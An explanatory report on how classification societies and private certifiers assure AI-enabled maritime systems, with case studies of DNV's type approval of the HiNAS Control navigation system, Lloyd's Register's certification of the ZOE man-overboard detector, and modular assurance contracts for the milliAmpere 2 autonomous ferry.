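# Classification Societies and Private Certifiers as Assurers of AI Systems

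## Who certifies, what a certificate says and who pays

Classification societies, notified bodies and commercial certification firms are mostly private organisations that check ships, medical devices and industrial equipment against written technical requirements. The company that makes or owns the product usually chooses the certifier and pays its fee. Insurers, governments and buyers then rely on the certificate, since few of them could inspect the product themselves. Some certifiers now also assess products that contain machine learning, the kind of AI in which software derives its behaviour from data. Policy researchers have proposed similar checks on the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products.

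### Classification societies

A classification society, or "class" for short, is a private body that writes technical rules for ships and offshore structures and surveys them against those rules. The first one grew out of marine insurance. In the eighteenth century, London's underwriters, who took on part of a voyage's risk in return for a premium, did business at Edward Lloyd's coffee house. They needed a way to judge the ships that owners asked them to insure, as Barnes recounts in *History lesson* (2024). In 1760 a society formed to register ships, and its earliest register covered 1764 to 1766. It graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and each ship's equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, which is where the expression "A1" comes from.

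Insurers used those grades to judge how risky a ship was to cover. Barnes stresses that the grades were not meant to judge safety or seaworthiness. They followed no clear rules, and their inconsistencies caused so much friction that a rival register appeared in 1799. Competition nearly bankrupted both registers before they merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, which soon published rules for building and surveying ships. Insurance people also founded Bureau Veritas in Antwerp in 1828, and common rules among Norwegian insurance societies led to the founding of Det Norske Veritas, now DNV, in 1864.

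The largest societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members class more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. According to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), a ship today is either in class or out of it. To have a ship classed, the builder submits design plans for review. Surveyors then attend the shipyard, the factories that supply key components such as steel and engines, and the sea trials. Once the ship is in service, a five-year cycle begins, with a survey every year, a fuller one about halfway through and a renewal survey that can take several weeks. If the owner misses the time window for an annual survey, class lapses automatically until a surveyor has completed it.

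A surveyor may board a given ship only once in twelve months and examines only a sample of its structure and machinery, guided by what the society has learned about where ships of that age corrode, crack or carry the most stress. The rules are based on the same kind of knowledge, gained from classing many ships over many years. Between visits, the society depends on the owner to report damage in good faith.

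According to IACS, a class certificate attests that the ship complies with the society's own published rules and should not be read as "a warranty of safety, fitness for purpose or seaworthiness". The society has no control over how the owner crews, runs and maintains the ship between surveys. Classification also generally excludes some matters that a layperson might expect a certificate to cover, such as the number and qualifications of the crew.

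### The same surveyor, working for the flag state

Every merchant ship also has a flag state, the country that registers it and must see that it meets international conventions on safety and pollution. The conventions assign the required surveys to the flag state's own officers but let the state delegate them, according to *Recognized Organizations*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency. Many flag states lack the expertise, staff or worldwide presence to do the surveys themselves, so they authorise classification societies to do them on their behalf. A society with this authority is called a recognised organisation.

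One inspection by a society can serve both the shipowner, who wants class, and the flag state, which wants proof that the ship is legal. According to IACS, the flag state accepts the class survey as the legal one where the two sets of requirements overlap, as they do for much of the hull and machinery. The main safety convention also requires ships to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or national standards that are equally safe. An owner who loses class will generally lose the flag state's construction and equipment certificates as well, so whether a ship may trade depends on a private contract.

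Governments have attached conditions to this delegation through IMO's *Code for Recognized Organizations (RO Code)* (2013), in force since 2015. A recognised organisation may not design, build, supply, own or maintain what it surveys, and may not depend substantially on a single commercial enterprise for its revenue. The flag state should keep enough knowledgeable staff to oversee the organisation and carry out extra surveys of its own.

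### Notified bodies and the authorities above them

The European Union relies on a similar delegation on land. For many products, a manufacturer may declare on its own authority that it has met the law, but riskier products must be assessed by a third party called a notified body. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products under a given EU law. It carries out a conformity assessment, which establishes whether a product meets the requirements that apply to it. The European Commission's *Notified bodies* describes this as "a service to manufacturers in an area of public interest", and manufacturers may choose any body with the right designation.

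Several layers of supervision sit above the notified body:

1. A would-be notified body usually seeks accreditation first. This is an authority's formal finding that a certifier is competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which must operate without profit and may not compete with certifiers or own shares in them. Accreditation bodies from other member states evaluate it in turn.
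2. The applicant takes its accreditation certificate to the notifying authority, the public authority responsible for designating and monitoring such bodies. A member state may skip accreditation, but must then send the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence of the applicant's competence.
3. The notifying authority informs the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant holds accreditation and two months if it does not.

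The detailed duties come from Decision 768/2008/EC, a European Union template for product laws. A notified body must be independent of the product and its maker, and may not take on consultancy that conflicts with its judgement. The pay of its managers and assessors may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. If a product falls short, the body must withhold the certificate. It must also tell other notified bodies that cover the same products about negative results, which makes it harder for a manufacturer that fails with one body to start afresh with another. The manufacturer remains legally responsible for the product. The EU's AI Act uses the same notification procedure, as the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*.

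### Commercial testing and certification firms

Many notified bodies belong to large commercial groups. Compliance Gate's *Notified Bodies in the European Union* gives Intertek and TÜV Rheinland as examples. These firms call their industry testing, inspection and certification (TIC). Its lobby group, the TIC Council, brought together 90 companies and organisations when it started in 2018, according to SGS's *Launching the TIC Council* (2018). The firms also work where no law requires a third party, as when a buyer hires one to inspect equipment before delivery.

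These firms and the classification societies now overlap. Bureau Veritas runs a classification society inside a testing, inspection and certification group. DNV has about 15,000 employees and classes ships, certifies management systems, verifies energy projects and sells software and advice, according to *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, a slide deck by DNV researcher Andreas Hafver (Hafver, 2025). A reader who sees "certified by DNV" therefore learns very little without knowing which document DNV issued.

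### What each document asserts

| Document | What the issuer asserts | What the issuer does not assert |
|---|---|---|
| Class certificate | The ship complies with the society's own rules | That the ship is safe or seaworthy, or that its crew is competent |
| Approval in principle | An early concept shows no evident obstacle to later approval | That the finished product will pass, or even that one exists |
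| Type approval | A product design meets stated rules, so later units need no assessment from scratch | That the product suits every ship or every use |
| Product certificate | A particular item has passed the survey and tests that the rules require | That the larger system around the item will work |
| Management system certificate | An organisation runs its processes in line with a stated standard | Anything about the performance of a product |
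| Recommended practice | Nothing about any product: this is published guidance on how to do something | That anyone has followed it; it binds only where a contract or rule adopts it |
| Statement of verification | A design, system or operation meets named requirements other than class rules | That those requirements were the right ones or were sufficient |

The approval in principle is the easiest of these to read too much into, partly because of how certifiers market it. In *Approval in Principle*, Lloyd's Register tells technology developers that an approval will give stakeholders confidence in their investment, but also warns that it does not guarantee regulatory approval. The American Bureau of Shipping attaches a list of conditions to its approvals in principle, along with a "road map" of the work left before final class approval, according to its *AIP Novel Concept Cutsheet*.

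A type approval requires much more. Under DNV's *Type approval scheme* (2021), both initial approval and renewal normally include a design assessment, tests on a specimen and a survey. The manufacturer can then use the approved design repeatedly instead of seeking approval case by case. For a product certificate, DNV requires an accredited laboratory to run the tests and has its own staff witness them.

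Shipping also has management system certificates. A society can certify a shipping company's safety management under the International Safety Management Code across a whole fleet, including ships that other societies class. The certificate covers how the company organises its work and gives no information about the thickness of a particular hull.

How much assurance a statement of verification gives depends on the requirements the verifier checked against. DNV explains that these may come from an industry standard, a regulation or the specification for a single project. The statement can be true whether the verifier used a demanding standard or a thin project specification, so a reader has to look up which one it was.

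### Assurance, assurance cases and operating limits

All these documents are supposed to provide *assurance*, meaning grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is or will be true. This definition follows the international standard ISO 15026-1, which Hafver quotes. For example, an owner who sees a ship's rudder respond correctly during sea trials has grounds for confidence that it will respond on the first voyage.

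An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links such a claim to evidence and states its assumptions. For a cargo ship, the claim might be that the hull can bear a full load. The evidence would be strength calculations and measurements of the plates, and the assumption would be that the crew will distribute the cargo properly. This structure lets a critic challenge one link at a time. For example, the conclusion can fail if the crew loads the ship badly, even if all the calculations are correct.

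The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work and to which the evidence about it is meant to apply. A harbour ferry's domain might be sheltered water, in daylight, with waves below a stated height. The term comes from automated systems, but classification has a similar concept in the navigation notation, which some societies use to limit a ship to coastal or sheltered waters or to certain environmental conditions. IACS notes that a ship with a restricted notation may have lighter structural parts. The ship's certificate would not cover its strength on the open ocean.

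### Why machine learning strains the model

An engineer can calculate how much load a hull will bear from the steel dimensions in its plans. A learned system has no equivalent plans. Its behaviour comes from its training data, and a reviewer who reads its code will learn little about how it will respond to a particular camera image. No one can write a specification that lists every image a camera at sea might deliver, so the assessor has to test a sample of images and infer from the results how the system will respond to others.

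Surveyors also sample hulls, but they know from long experience where steel tends to fail, and they look there. Learned systems can fail on inputs that look ordinary to a person, and certifiers have few years of service records to guide them. Hafver counts limited knowledge and experience among the main difficulties of assuring AI, along with complexity, frequent change and responsibility spread across many suppliers.

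An AI system that performs well in the waters where its developer collected the data may do worse in another port with different weather, lights and traffic, even if its software is unchanged. Developers also change the software often. A type approval saves work because later units match the one the certifier tested, but after retraining, the certifier can no longer assume they match.

When DNV (2023) launched nine new or updated recommended practices for industrial AI and its digital building blocks, it argued that mechanical and electrical systems degrade over years, while AI-enabled systems change within milliseconds. A conventional DNV certificate, normally valid for three to five years, "could be invalidated with each collected data point". Taken literally, this holds only for a system that keeps learning in service. Many products keep their model fixed between releases, and new data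 do not change such a model. New data can, however, reveal that conditions have drifted from those in which the developer gathered the evidence, and that evidence then no longer adequately supports the certificate. DNV was also promoting its own remedy, which is to repeat the assurance work at least as often as the system changes. Its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671 applies this approach to AI-enabled systems. The announcement did not say how far a five-year certificate would still hold under this approach, or what it would cost the customer.

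### Who pays

The company under assessment usually picks the certifier, signs the contract and pays the bill. When a shipyard builds a ship for DNV class, the contract is normally between DNV and the yard. A component maker pays a price that depends on the number and type of products, the tests and the surveyor's travel. DNV gives the results only to the customer who ordered them and regards them as that customer's property. Notified bodies also work for the manufacturers who select them. Lloyd's Register's profit goes to a charitable foundation that owns it, while other certifiers have ordinary shareholders.

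Payment by the client raises a question about independence. A certifier that refuses a certificate, or asks for expensive changes, risks losing the customer to a competitor. The rules on recognised organisations and notified bodies restrict ownership ties, consultancy and staff bonuses, and require freedom from financial pressure in general terms, but they still allow the client to pay the certifier. Certifiers also value being helpful. Lloyd's Register advertises its certification service as "a collaborative partnership" and promises to do more than report a pass or a fail. A field experiment on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether payment by the client distorts an assessor's findings.

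Certifiers must be competent as well as independent. A surveyor with decades of experience inspecting welds and engines may have no experience with trained models, and the people who know a model best usually work for the company that built it. Accreditation is meant to establish whether a certifier is competent, but the accreditation body needs standards to judge by and assessors who understand the technology.

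## The type approval of the HiNAS Control navigation system

HiNAS Control is a navigation system for large ships that detects nearby vessels and obstacles, assesses the risk of collision and can steer the ship clear. Its maker, Avikus, is a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai. In April 2026 the group announced that DNV had type-approved the system, which allows Avikus to reuse the approved design from ship to ship. Classification societies already had common rules for ship software, but they wrote them with conventional control systems in mind, whose correct output an engineer can specify in advance.

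### How class certifies ordinary ship software

IACS members follow shared minimum rules called unified requirements. One of these, UR E22, *Computer-based systems* (IACS, 2023), covers the software behind a ship's control, alarm, monitoring, safety and internal communication systems. The current revision applies to ships contracted for construction from July 2024. UR E22 sorts systems by the harm their failure could cause.

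| Category | If the system fails | Examples | What the society checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No danger to people, ship or environment | Fuel monitoring, closed-circuit television, entertainment | Normally nothing |
| II | Danger could follow eventually | Fuel oil treatment, alarms for propulsion machinery | Documents, witnessed tests and control of changes |
| III | Danger could follow immediately | Steering control, propulsion control, electric power | The same, plus stricter limits on data links |

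The supplier of a category II or III system must run a recognised quality system, such as ISO 9001, and submit a description of the product for the society's approval. The description covers the product's functions, its connections to other equipment and its response to failures. A surveyor then watches the factory acceptance test, where the supplier runs the ship's own software, normally on the hardware that will go on board, and simulates faults. The surveyor also witnesses tests on the ship to check that the system works with the machinery around it and that a failure in one system does not cause another to fail.

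Surveyors can do all this without reading the code. E22 calls for suppliers to verify software by "black-box" methods, varying the inputs and observing the outputs. The society sees the supplier's software test reports only on request. This works well when a specification states which output should follow which input.

After the factory test, the supplier may change the software only under a documented procedure. Before each change, someone must analyse its likely effects and decide whether the society has to approve it first. The crew must be able to return to the previous version if the update fails. If a change doesn't need prior approval, the society generally reviews the records at the annual survey, so a ship can run new software for months before a surveyor checks the change.

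E22 also requires a regression test after each update to confirm that functions the change should not have affected still work. This is harder to apply to a learned system, because the supplier can't easily name the functions that retraining should have left unchanged.

Cyber security has its own requirements. IACS's *Cyber resilience of ships* (2023, UR E26) deals with attacks on a whole ship's control systems. IACS's *Cyber resilience of on-board systems and equipment* (2023, UR E27) sets minimum requirements for individual products but leaves the functionality of their software to E22, so a cyber certificate gives no evidence that a product does its job.

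Common rules have not led to a common certificate. By December 2025, Techcross, which makes ballast water treatment systems, had obtained cyber security type approvals from five societies, according to MarineLink's *Classification News* (2026). All five were for the same two products, which meet the same requirement, E27.

### Faults found with simulated ships

Some owners pay for hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing, which is more rigorous than E22 requires. *Hardware-in-the-loop testing of marine control systems* (Skjetne and Egeland, 2006) proposed using a simulator to verify and certify ship software. Engineers connect the real control computer to a simulation of the ship's engines, sensors and motion, which sends it the signals it would receive at sea. They can then simulate the failure of a sensor or thruster without endangering anyone. According to DNV's *HIL testing*, the manufacturer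 can keep its code secret, but the testers need a functional description of the system and detailed knowledge of its inputs and outputs.

Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing has found more than 14,000 issues in more than 500 control systems since 2002, or about 28 per system, according to DNV's *HIL Testing for Offshore Systems*. DNV sells this service and does not break the total down by severity, so a mislabelled alarm may count as much as a fault that could disable the steering. Suppliers would also have caught some of these issues later, during commissioning. Even so, the total suggests that makers' own tests miss many issues that an outside tester can find.

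Such faults can be expensive. In 2012 an electrician on a deepwater drilling rig was tracing a network error in the controls of the blowout preventer, the valve assembly that seals a well in an emergency, when the rig suddenly sent an emergency disconnect signal and detached from the well. gCaptain recounted the incident when it reported that DNV GL, now DNV, had bought Marine Cybernetics, the university spin-off that pioneered hardware-in-the-loop testing. The successor to Marine Cybernetics offers both independent testing and consultancy, according to DNV's *Control Systems and Cybernetics Advisory*.

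A simulator can easily feed a steering computer an artificial wind reading. A system that relies on cameras needs simulated images, and good test results count for less if those images don't look like real conditions at sea, such as a rainy night.

### From approval in principle to type approval

HiNAS Control went through five main steps in a little over three years. On 31 January 2023, the Korean Register, a classification society, and the Liberian Registry, which administers Liberia's merchant fleet, gave HiNAS 2.0 an approval in principle, according to The Maritime Executive's *KR & LISCR Award AiP for Autonomous Navigation System HiNAS 2.0* (2023). They had signed a joint development agreement with Avikus and its parent shipbuilder and then reviewed classification rules and standards, according to Offshore Energy's *Hyundai Intelligent Navigation Assistant System secures backing from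 KR, Liberian Registry*.

In June 2023 the Korean Register issued a statement under its new procedure for qualifying new technology, which has four stages: feasibility, prototype validation, system integration and operational assessment. HiNAS Control had completed the third stage, according to Avikus' *New Technology Qualification of Autonomous Navigation System from Korean Register*, and the operational assessment remained. The Korean Register carried out a risk assessment and a technical evaluation. An executive at HD Hyundai's shipbuilding arm said that the testing had covered various scenarios in a "virtual test drive system" at the group's centre. The maker's group therefore supplied both the product and the simulator. The announcement does not give the number of scenarios or the results.

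DNV issued its first document, a design verification report, at the Gastech trade fair in September 2023, and Liberia added another approval in principle. DNV assessed the design under its guideline DNV-CG-0264, together with risk assessments and relevant standards.

DNV's guideline *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021) offers two routes. One is for new ways of operating a ship that challenge the legal minimum crew, and the flag state gives final approval. The other is for technology developers who want DNV to verify what their product can do. The guideline covers four concepts. Three of them move tasks to a control centre off the ship or assume that such a centre exists. HiNAS Control fits the fourth, the "decision supported navigational watch", in which the system assists an officer on the bridge who remains in charge.

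In June 2025 DNV issued a type approval design certificate. According to Avikus (2025), it confirmed that the design followed the guideline's principles and functional guidance on decision support, collision avoidance and navigation. A full type approval normally adds specimen tests and a survey, which may have occupied the ten months before the final announcement.

For the type approval, DNV evaluated how the system avoids collisions under the international collision regulations (COLREGs). It also checked the alarms, the display of navigational information and the control of the ship, according to Avikus. Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Avikus Receives World's First Type Approval* adds that DNV evaluated how the system detects vessels and obstacles at night and in severe weather.

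Neither announcement of the type approval gives a detection rate, a false alarm rate, the number of simulated encounters or a list of situations in which the system failed. A shipowner can learn from them which topics DNV covered, but not how well HiNAS Control performed on any of them. Many owners ordered the system before it was certified. HD Hyundai has fitted it as standard on the ships it builds since 2023, and total orders had passed 500 when the approval was announced.

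Avikus has publicised one performance figure, for fuel savings. In October 2025 the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) issued a statement of compliance for a framework that predicts how much fuel HiNAS Control saves. Avikus wrote the framework, and ABS reviewed it against existing international standards (ABS, 2025). Avikus's chief executive called the result "data-driven proof" and spoke of savings of 4 to 5 per cent, but the statement covers the method of calculation, not the savings themselves.

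### "Without additional verification"

According to Avikus, the type approval means that HiNAS Control "can be installed without additional verification". But under E22, type approval "will normally not yield exemption from vessel-specific system certification", because the society must check each ship's own functions, settings and installation.

E22 may not apply to HiNAS Control in full. IACS excludes systems that statutory rules already cover, such as the navigation equipment required by the main safety convention, SOLAS. HiNAS Control supplements that equipment. It combines data from the ship's navigation instruments and sends commands to the steering and the engine, whose control systems E22 puts in its highest category. A classification society would have to decide how E22 applies to the product.

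There would be practical reasons to check each ship even if E22 did not apply. A loaded tanker takes much longer to turn or stop than a small container ship, so it may need to start a manoeuvre earlier. A crane can also block a camera's view on one ship but not on another. DNV could not have assessed these differences for each ship when it approved a product meant for many kinds of ship.

DNV's own scheme also separates approval of the product from approval of the ship. DNV's *AROS Class Notations* describes notations for autonomous and remotely operated ships, which a vessel earns by meeting requirements for its navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. When DNV issued the design certificate in 2025, its regional manager called the certificate a step towards such a notation for ships that use decision support, which implies that product approval alone is not enough to earn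 one.

Avikus's claim is defensible in a narrower form. DNV presumably won't repeat its assessment of the standard design for every ship, which saves effort on a product with hundreds of orders. The installation and later software changes still need checking. The announcement does not identify the software version that DNV approved or explain what happens to the approval if Avikus retrains the detection model.

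### Writing the requirements with the customer

Avikus also reports that it worked with DNV for more than three years to define the safety requirements for its system and establish how to verify them. Asia Business Daily describes the two as having done this "jointly". DNV published the first edition of its guideline in 2018 and the current one in 2021, before the collaboration began in 2022, so the general framework was DNV's. The two companies could have worked out the details together, such as how early the system must detect a small boat or which encounters it must handle.

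DNV deliberately left that kind of detail open because it considers autonomous shipping too immature for detailed rules on every concept to be "possible or desirable", and it plans to develop its guidance as it learns from projects. This immaturity is the main argument for writing requirements with a client. When no standard exists, the maker often knows best where its sensors fail, and a certifier that drafted rules alone might test the wrong things. Class rules for steel ships also grew out of experience with particular vessels. Owners were already ordering HiNAS Control, so if societies had refused to certify anything until governments agreed on a standard, ships would have used the system without any society having examined it.

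However, a maker that helps to write the requirements for its own product can steer them towards what the product already does well, even in good faith. Any hazard that both partners overlook will be missing from the requirements and from the tests. After three years of shared work, the certifier also has a stake in a successful outcome. International rules forbid a recognised organisation to design what it surveys. Defining requirements is a different activity, but the two may be hard to keep separate during such close work on one product.

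The flag state, which is supposed to oversee the societies that work for it, was also a partner in this case. The Liberian Registry announced an agreement with Avikus, Hyundai Heavy Industries and DNV under which the registry would help develop the technology, while Avikus sought an approval in principle from both DNV and the registry.

Avikus expects its approval to inform more detailed international standards and hopes to make HiNAS Control a standard technology, so competitors could one day have to meet requirements based on Avikus's design. The DNV team that approves autonomous ships also published the guideline, and its members advise flag states in the international negotiations. They probably know the subject as well as anyone in shipping, but this also means that few people outside the team could notice its mistakes.

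The argument for collaboration is convincing when applied to drafting the product's detailed requirements, but it does not justify leaving those requirements and the test results unpublished. If DNV and Avikus published them, rival makers, seafarers' unions and insurers could look for hazards missing from the requirements without Avikus having to disclose its code.

### The IMO code and the work it leaves to class

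In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted its first code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, as the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains, and governments have been free to use it since 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments will first gather experience with the voluntary code and start on a mandatory version in 2028. They expect to adopt the mandatory version by July 2030, and it would take effect on 1 January 2032.

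The code sets goals and mostly leaves open how a ship should reach them. The general aim is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. A human master must remain responsible at all times, though not necessarily on board, and must have the means to intervene. Each autonomous function needs a defined operational design domain, and the system should be able to detect whether it is still inside that domain. To avoid collisions, the code calls for "timely" changes of course or speed within safe operating limits. It does not specify how many minutes before a possible collision counts as timely, or what share of small boats a camera must detect.

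A ship counts as autonomous under the code only if its technology augments or replaces functions that the crew would otherwise perform and the flag state considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The code therefore may or may not apply to a ship that uses HiNAS Control as a collision avoidance assistant with an officer on watch.

Where the code does apply, approval covers the whole ship and has five steps:

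1. The applicant, called the submitter, describes how the ship will operate and drafts a preliminary design.
2. The flag state reviews that design, a risk assessment and a plan for testing.
3. The submitter carries out the tests. Simulation may form part of them but should not replace full-scale trials, for which the flag state can issue a provisional certificate.
4. The flag state gives final approval once the evidence meets the agreed criteria.
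5. The ship enters service, and changes to its systems or its way of operating can reopen the assessment.

The submitter and the flag state agree on the evaluation criteria at the start, so cooperation between the applicant and the examiner is now part of the international procedure. Under the code, a public authority makes the final decision, but it may authorise a classification society to issue the certificate. The ship then needs regular surveys, and further ones after major modifications, which can include software updates that may affect compatibility, security or stability.

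Classification societies also have to supply much of the technical content. In *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article published by DNV, Kasimatis writes that flag states and their authorised societies will continue to assess projects case by case. Kasimatis describes DNV's frameworks as the tools that turn the code's expectations into an assurance case for a particular project. For example, the code requires software to be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes. Until at least 2032, a society working with its client will often have to decide what a neural network's maker must show to meet that requirement.

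### A detector with a standard to meet

In April 2026, the same month as the HiNAS Control announcement, Lloyd's Register certified another maritime AI product, Zelim's ZOE, which uses cameras and computer vision to detect people falling overboard. Lloyd's Register certified ZOE under an existing international standard for such systems, ISO 21195:2020.

Gibson reports in *Zelim's ZOE named as world's first fully certified man-overboard detection system* that ZOE detected 97 per cent of simulated falls during a 90-day trial aboard the cruise ship *Ambition*, above the standard's minimum. It produced one false alarm a day, according to New Atlas. The significance of the 97 per cent figure depends on how many falls the testers simulated and in what weather. A cruise line can ask Zelim for those details and compare them with a rival's result under the same standard. The HiNAS Control announcements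 give no test result that a buyer could question or compare in this way.

The task explains part of the difference. A person has either gone overboard or not, so a tester can drop a dummy and record whether the alarm sounds. A collision avoidance system must respond to several ships at once, some of which may break the rules, and experienced officers can disagree about the best response. A single percentage would not adequately describe its performance, but DNV could still publish the encounters it tested and their outcomes.

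When a standard comes before the product, certification can also be slow. ISO 21195 had existed for about six years before a product fully met it. *Zelim's ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (2026), a Zelim release carried by The Maritime Executive, says cruise lines had been waiting "for a long time" for a certified system.

The cruise industry and technology providers also helped to write this standard, along with the US Coast Guard, according to Marine Industry News' *AI-powered MOB system gains Lloyd's Register certification after 90-day trial*. But these groups had different interests, and they set the minimum performance requirements years before Lloyd's Register tested ZOE. Any competitor or customer can buy the resulting 15-page document, ISO's *Ships and marine technology* (2020).

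## DNV's recommended practice applied to an autonomous ferry

Lloyd's Register could test a man-overboard detector against a figure others had set years earlier. Most industrial products that contain AI have no such standard, so someone must first work out what their makers should prove. DNV's general method for doing this is its recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023). According to its catalogue entry, the practice covers how to learn more about a system's behaviour, how to write requirements for each case and how to show that the system meets them throughout its life. It excludes the organisations behind the system, including their management systems and work processes.

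DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems*, an introduction on the company's website, says that any organisation that builds, sells, uses or is affected by an AI system may apply the practice. DNV calls the copy of the practice complimentary, but outsiders may find it harder to obtain because readers need an account on DNV's Veracity platform and a subscription to its standards database.

### Requirements made to order

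The practice distinguishes an *AI component*, a unit of software that performs a specific task, from the *AI-enabled system* that contains or relies on it. A model that finds boats in camera images is a component, and the ship that steers by its output is a system. Testers can measure the model's accuracy separately, but its effect on passengers depends on how the rest of the ship uses its output.

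Operations Engineer's *Trustworthy and responsible AI*, which summarizes the practice, explains that this effect also depends on the component's *agency*. Agency covers how people and other parts of the system use the component, how much authority it has over them and how far it acts without supervision. A detector has little agency if it only draws a box on an officer's screen, and more if it can slow the ship. Greater agency can reduce risk if the software does the job better than a person would.

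Six principles guide the work. The assessor should consider everyone with an interest in the system, argue from evidence, study the system as a whole, concentrate on the largest uncertainties and possible harms, divide the work into modules and repeat it throughout the system's life. DNV's *AssuranceOps* describes the resulting process and gives the example of a ship in fog:

1. The assessor describes the system, identifies what its stakeholders care about and turns those concerns into requirements and claims. A concern about collisions becomes the claim that the ship can navigate safely when visibility drops.
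2. The assessor plans how to support the claim. It may depend on two smaller claims, that the vision model can handle reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions.
3. Tests, simulations and monitoring supply evidence for each claim.
4. The assessor judges whether the evidence justifies confidence. If it does not, the developer may have to change the system.

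Hafver explains that the practice sets requirements for this process, which produces the requirements for the product. Two competent teams could therefore follow the practice faithfully and set different detection thresholds for the same ship.

Three companion documents are narrower. According to GlobalSpec, DNV-RP-0665 covers machine learning and refers to DNV's practices on data quality and digital twins. DNV-RP-0510 covers data-driven models, and DNV-RP-0513 covers simulation models, whose realism matters when an assessor relies on simulated tests.

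### A ferry too complicated for one argument

The best public example of the method concerns milliAmpere 2, a small electric passenger ferry owned by the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). In a three-week trial in September 2022, it carried about 1,500 passengers on 400 crossings of a canal in Trondheim. DNV led a research project on how to assure the ferry. The project's partners included NTNU and Zeabuz, an NTNU spin-off that develops autonomous ferry systems. According to DNV's *TRUstworthy, Safe and Sustainable Transport for all*, the Research Council of Norway paid part of the cost, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority sat in the reference group. Lera St. Clair reports in *Autonomous urban mobility* that Zeabuz's chief executive expected building trust in the ferry system to take about as many resources as building the system itself.

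The project first tried to write a single assurance case for the claim that the ferry navigates safely. Two of the DNV researchers, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), report in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that this proved impractical. The argument needed too many steps with too many dependencies between them, and responsibility was spread across several companies that did not necessarily want to show each other the details of their products. The researchers therefore split the argument into modules that different parties could assure separately.

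*Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design and Simulation-based Verification* (Glomsrud, Kemna et al., 2024) applies a framework called Assurance of Digital Assets to an autonomous ferry. Like DNV-RP-0671, the framework is modular and iterative and covers the whole life of the system. The paper does not cite the recommended practice or check the ferry against its text, so it illustrates the method but is not an assessment under the practice. Employees of DNV, Zeabuz and NTNU wrote the paper, so the ferry's developer and owner helped to write the argument for its safety.

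### Contracts between components

The modules connect through *assume-guarantee contracts*. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2024) adapts this idea from computer science. A contract is a pair K = (A, G), where A is a finite set of assumptions about everything outside the component and G is a guarantee about what the component will do. The component satisfies the contract if G holds whenever all the assumptions in A hold. If any assumption is false, G need not hold.

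To avoid collisions, the ferry needs to know what is around it, decide what to do and then do it. Glomsrud and colleagues wrote contracts for each of these functions and for whoever configures the ferry:

| Part | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | A1: obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | G1: estimates and predictions of obstacles' size, position and movement, within an agreed accuracy; G2: the same accuracy for the ferry's own position and movement |
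| Decision (motion planning) | A1: the route and minimum distance are valid; A2: obstacle data are accurate enough; A3: data about the ferry are accurate enough; A4: the ferry carries out commands accurately enough | G2: the next command keeps the ferry in a safe state, allowing for the inaccuracy of the other parts |
| Action (dynamic positioning) | A1: it receives a command that states the desired position and movement | G1: it brings the ferry into that state, within an agreed accuracy |
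| Person or system responsible for the ferry | None listed | G1: the route and minimum distance are valid |

The ferry as a whole guarantees a safe minimum distance from obstacles, and the decision component takes over this guarantee as its G1. The component's main contract can be written as K = ({A1, A2, A3, A4}, G2).

Each of the decision component's four assumptions corresponds to a guarantee elsewhere in the table. For example, the component assumes in A2 that it receives accurate obstacle data, which situational awareness guarantees in G1. If G1 implies A2, it *discharges* that assumption, and the component's developer can rely on the data without inspecting the tracking software. Contract theory calls this link a refinement. The other guarantee from situational awareness discharges A3, a guarantee from dynamic positioning discharges A4, and one from the person responsible for the ferry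 discharges A1.

The accuracies also have to match. Suppose the tracker guarantees a boat's position to within 5 metres, but the planner assumes 3 metres. Each component may satisfy its own contract, but the tracker's guarantee doesn't meet the planner's assumption. The companies can fix this with a more accurate tracker or a more cautious planner.

As an invented example of allowing for the inaccuracy, suppose the ferry must stay 20 metres from other boats. If the estimated position of another boat can be wrong by 3 metres, the ferry's own estimated position by 1 metre and the execution of a command by 1 metre, the planner has to aim for at least 25 metres. The published contracts contain no such figures and refer only to a minimum agreed accuracy. Glomsrud and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee must be exact and quantitative before anyone can test it.

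### From a hazard to a simulation test

The researchers derived the contracts from a hazard analysis based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. One hazard can be followed through their steps:

1. The ferry could come too close to a boat during a crossing. It travels along a fixed path and avoids collisions only by changing its speed.
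2. The analysts list commands that could cause this. The planner might issue no command, or it might order the wrong speed, position or heading. In this example it orders too high a speed.
3. They look for causes of that command in four places: the instructions given to the planner, the planner itself, its information about the world and the equipment that carries out its commands. Here, the tracker has placed the boat farther away than it really is.
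4. They turn this cause into a pair of requirements. The planner assumes obstacle data of an agreed accuracy, and situational awareness guarantees it.
5. A simulator then sends the planner obstacle data with errors up to the agreed limit, while testers vary the boats' positions, speeds and courses. The planner fails if the ferry comes closer than the minimum distance.

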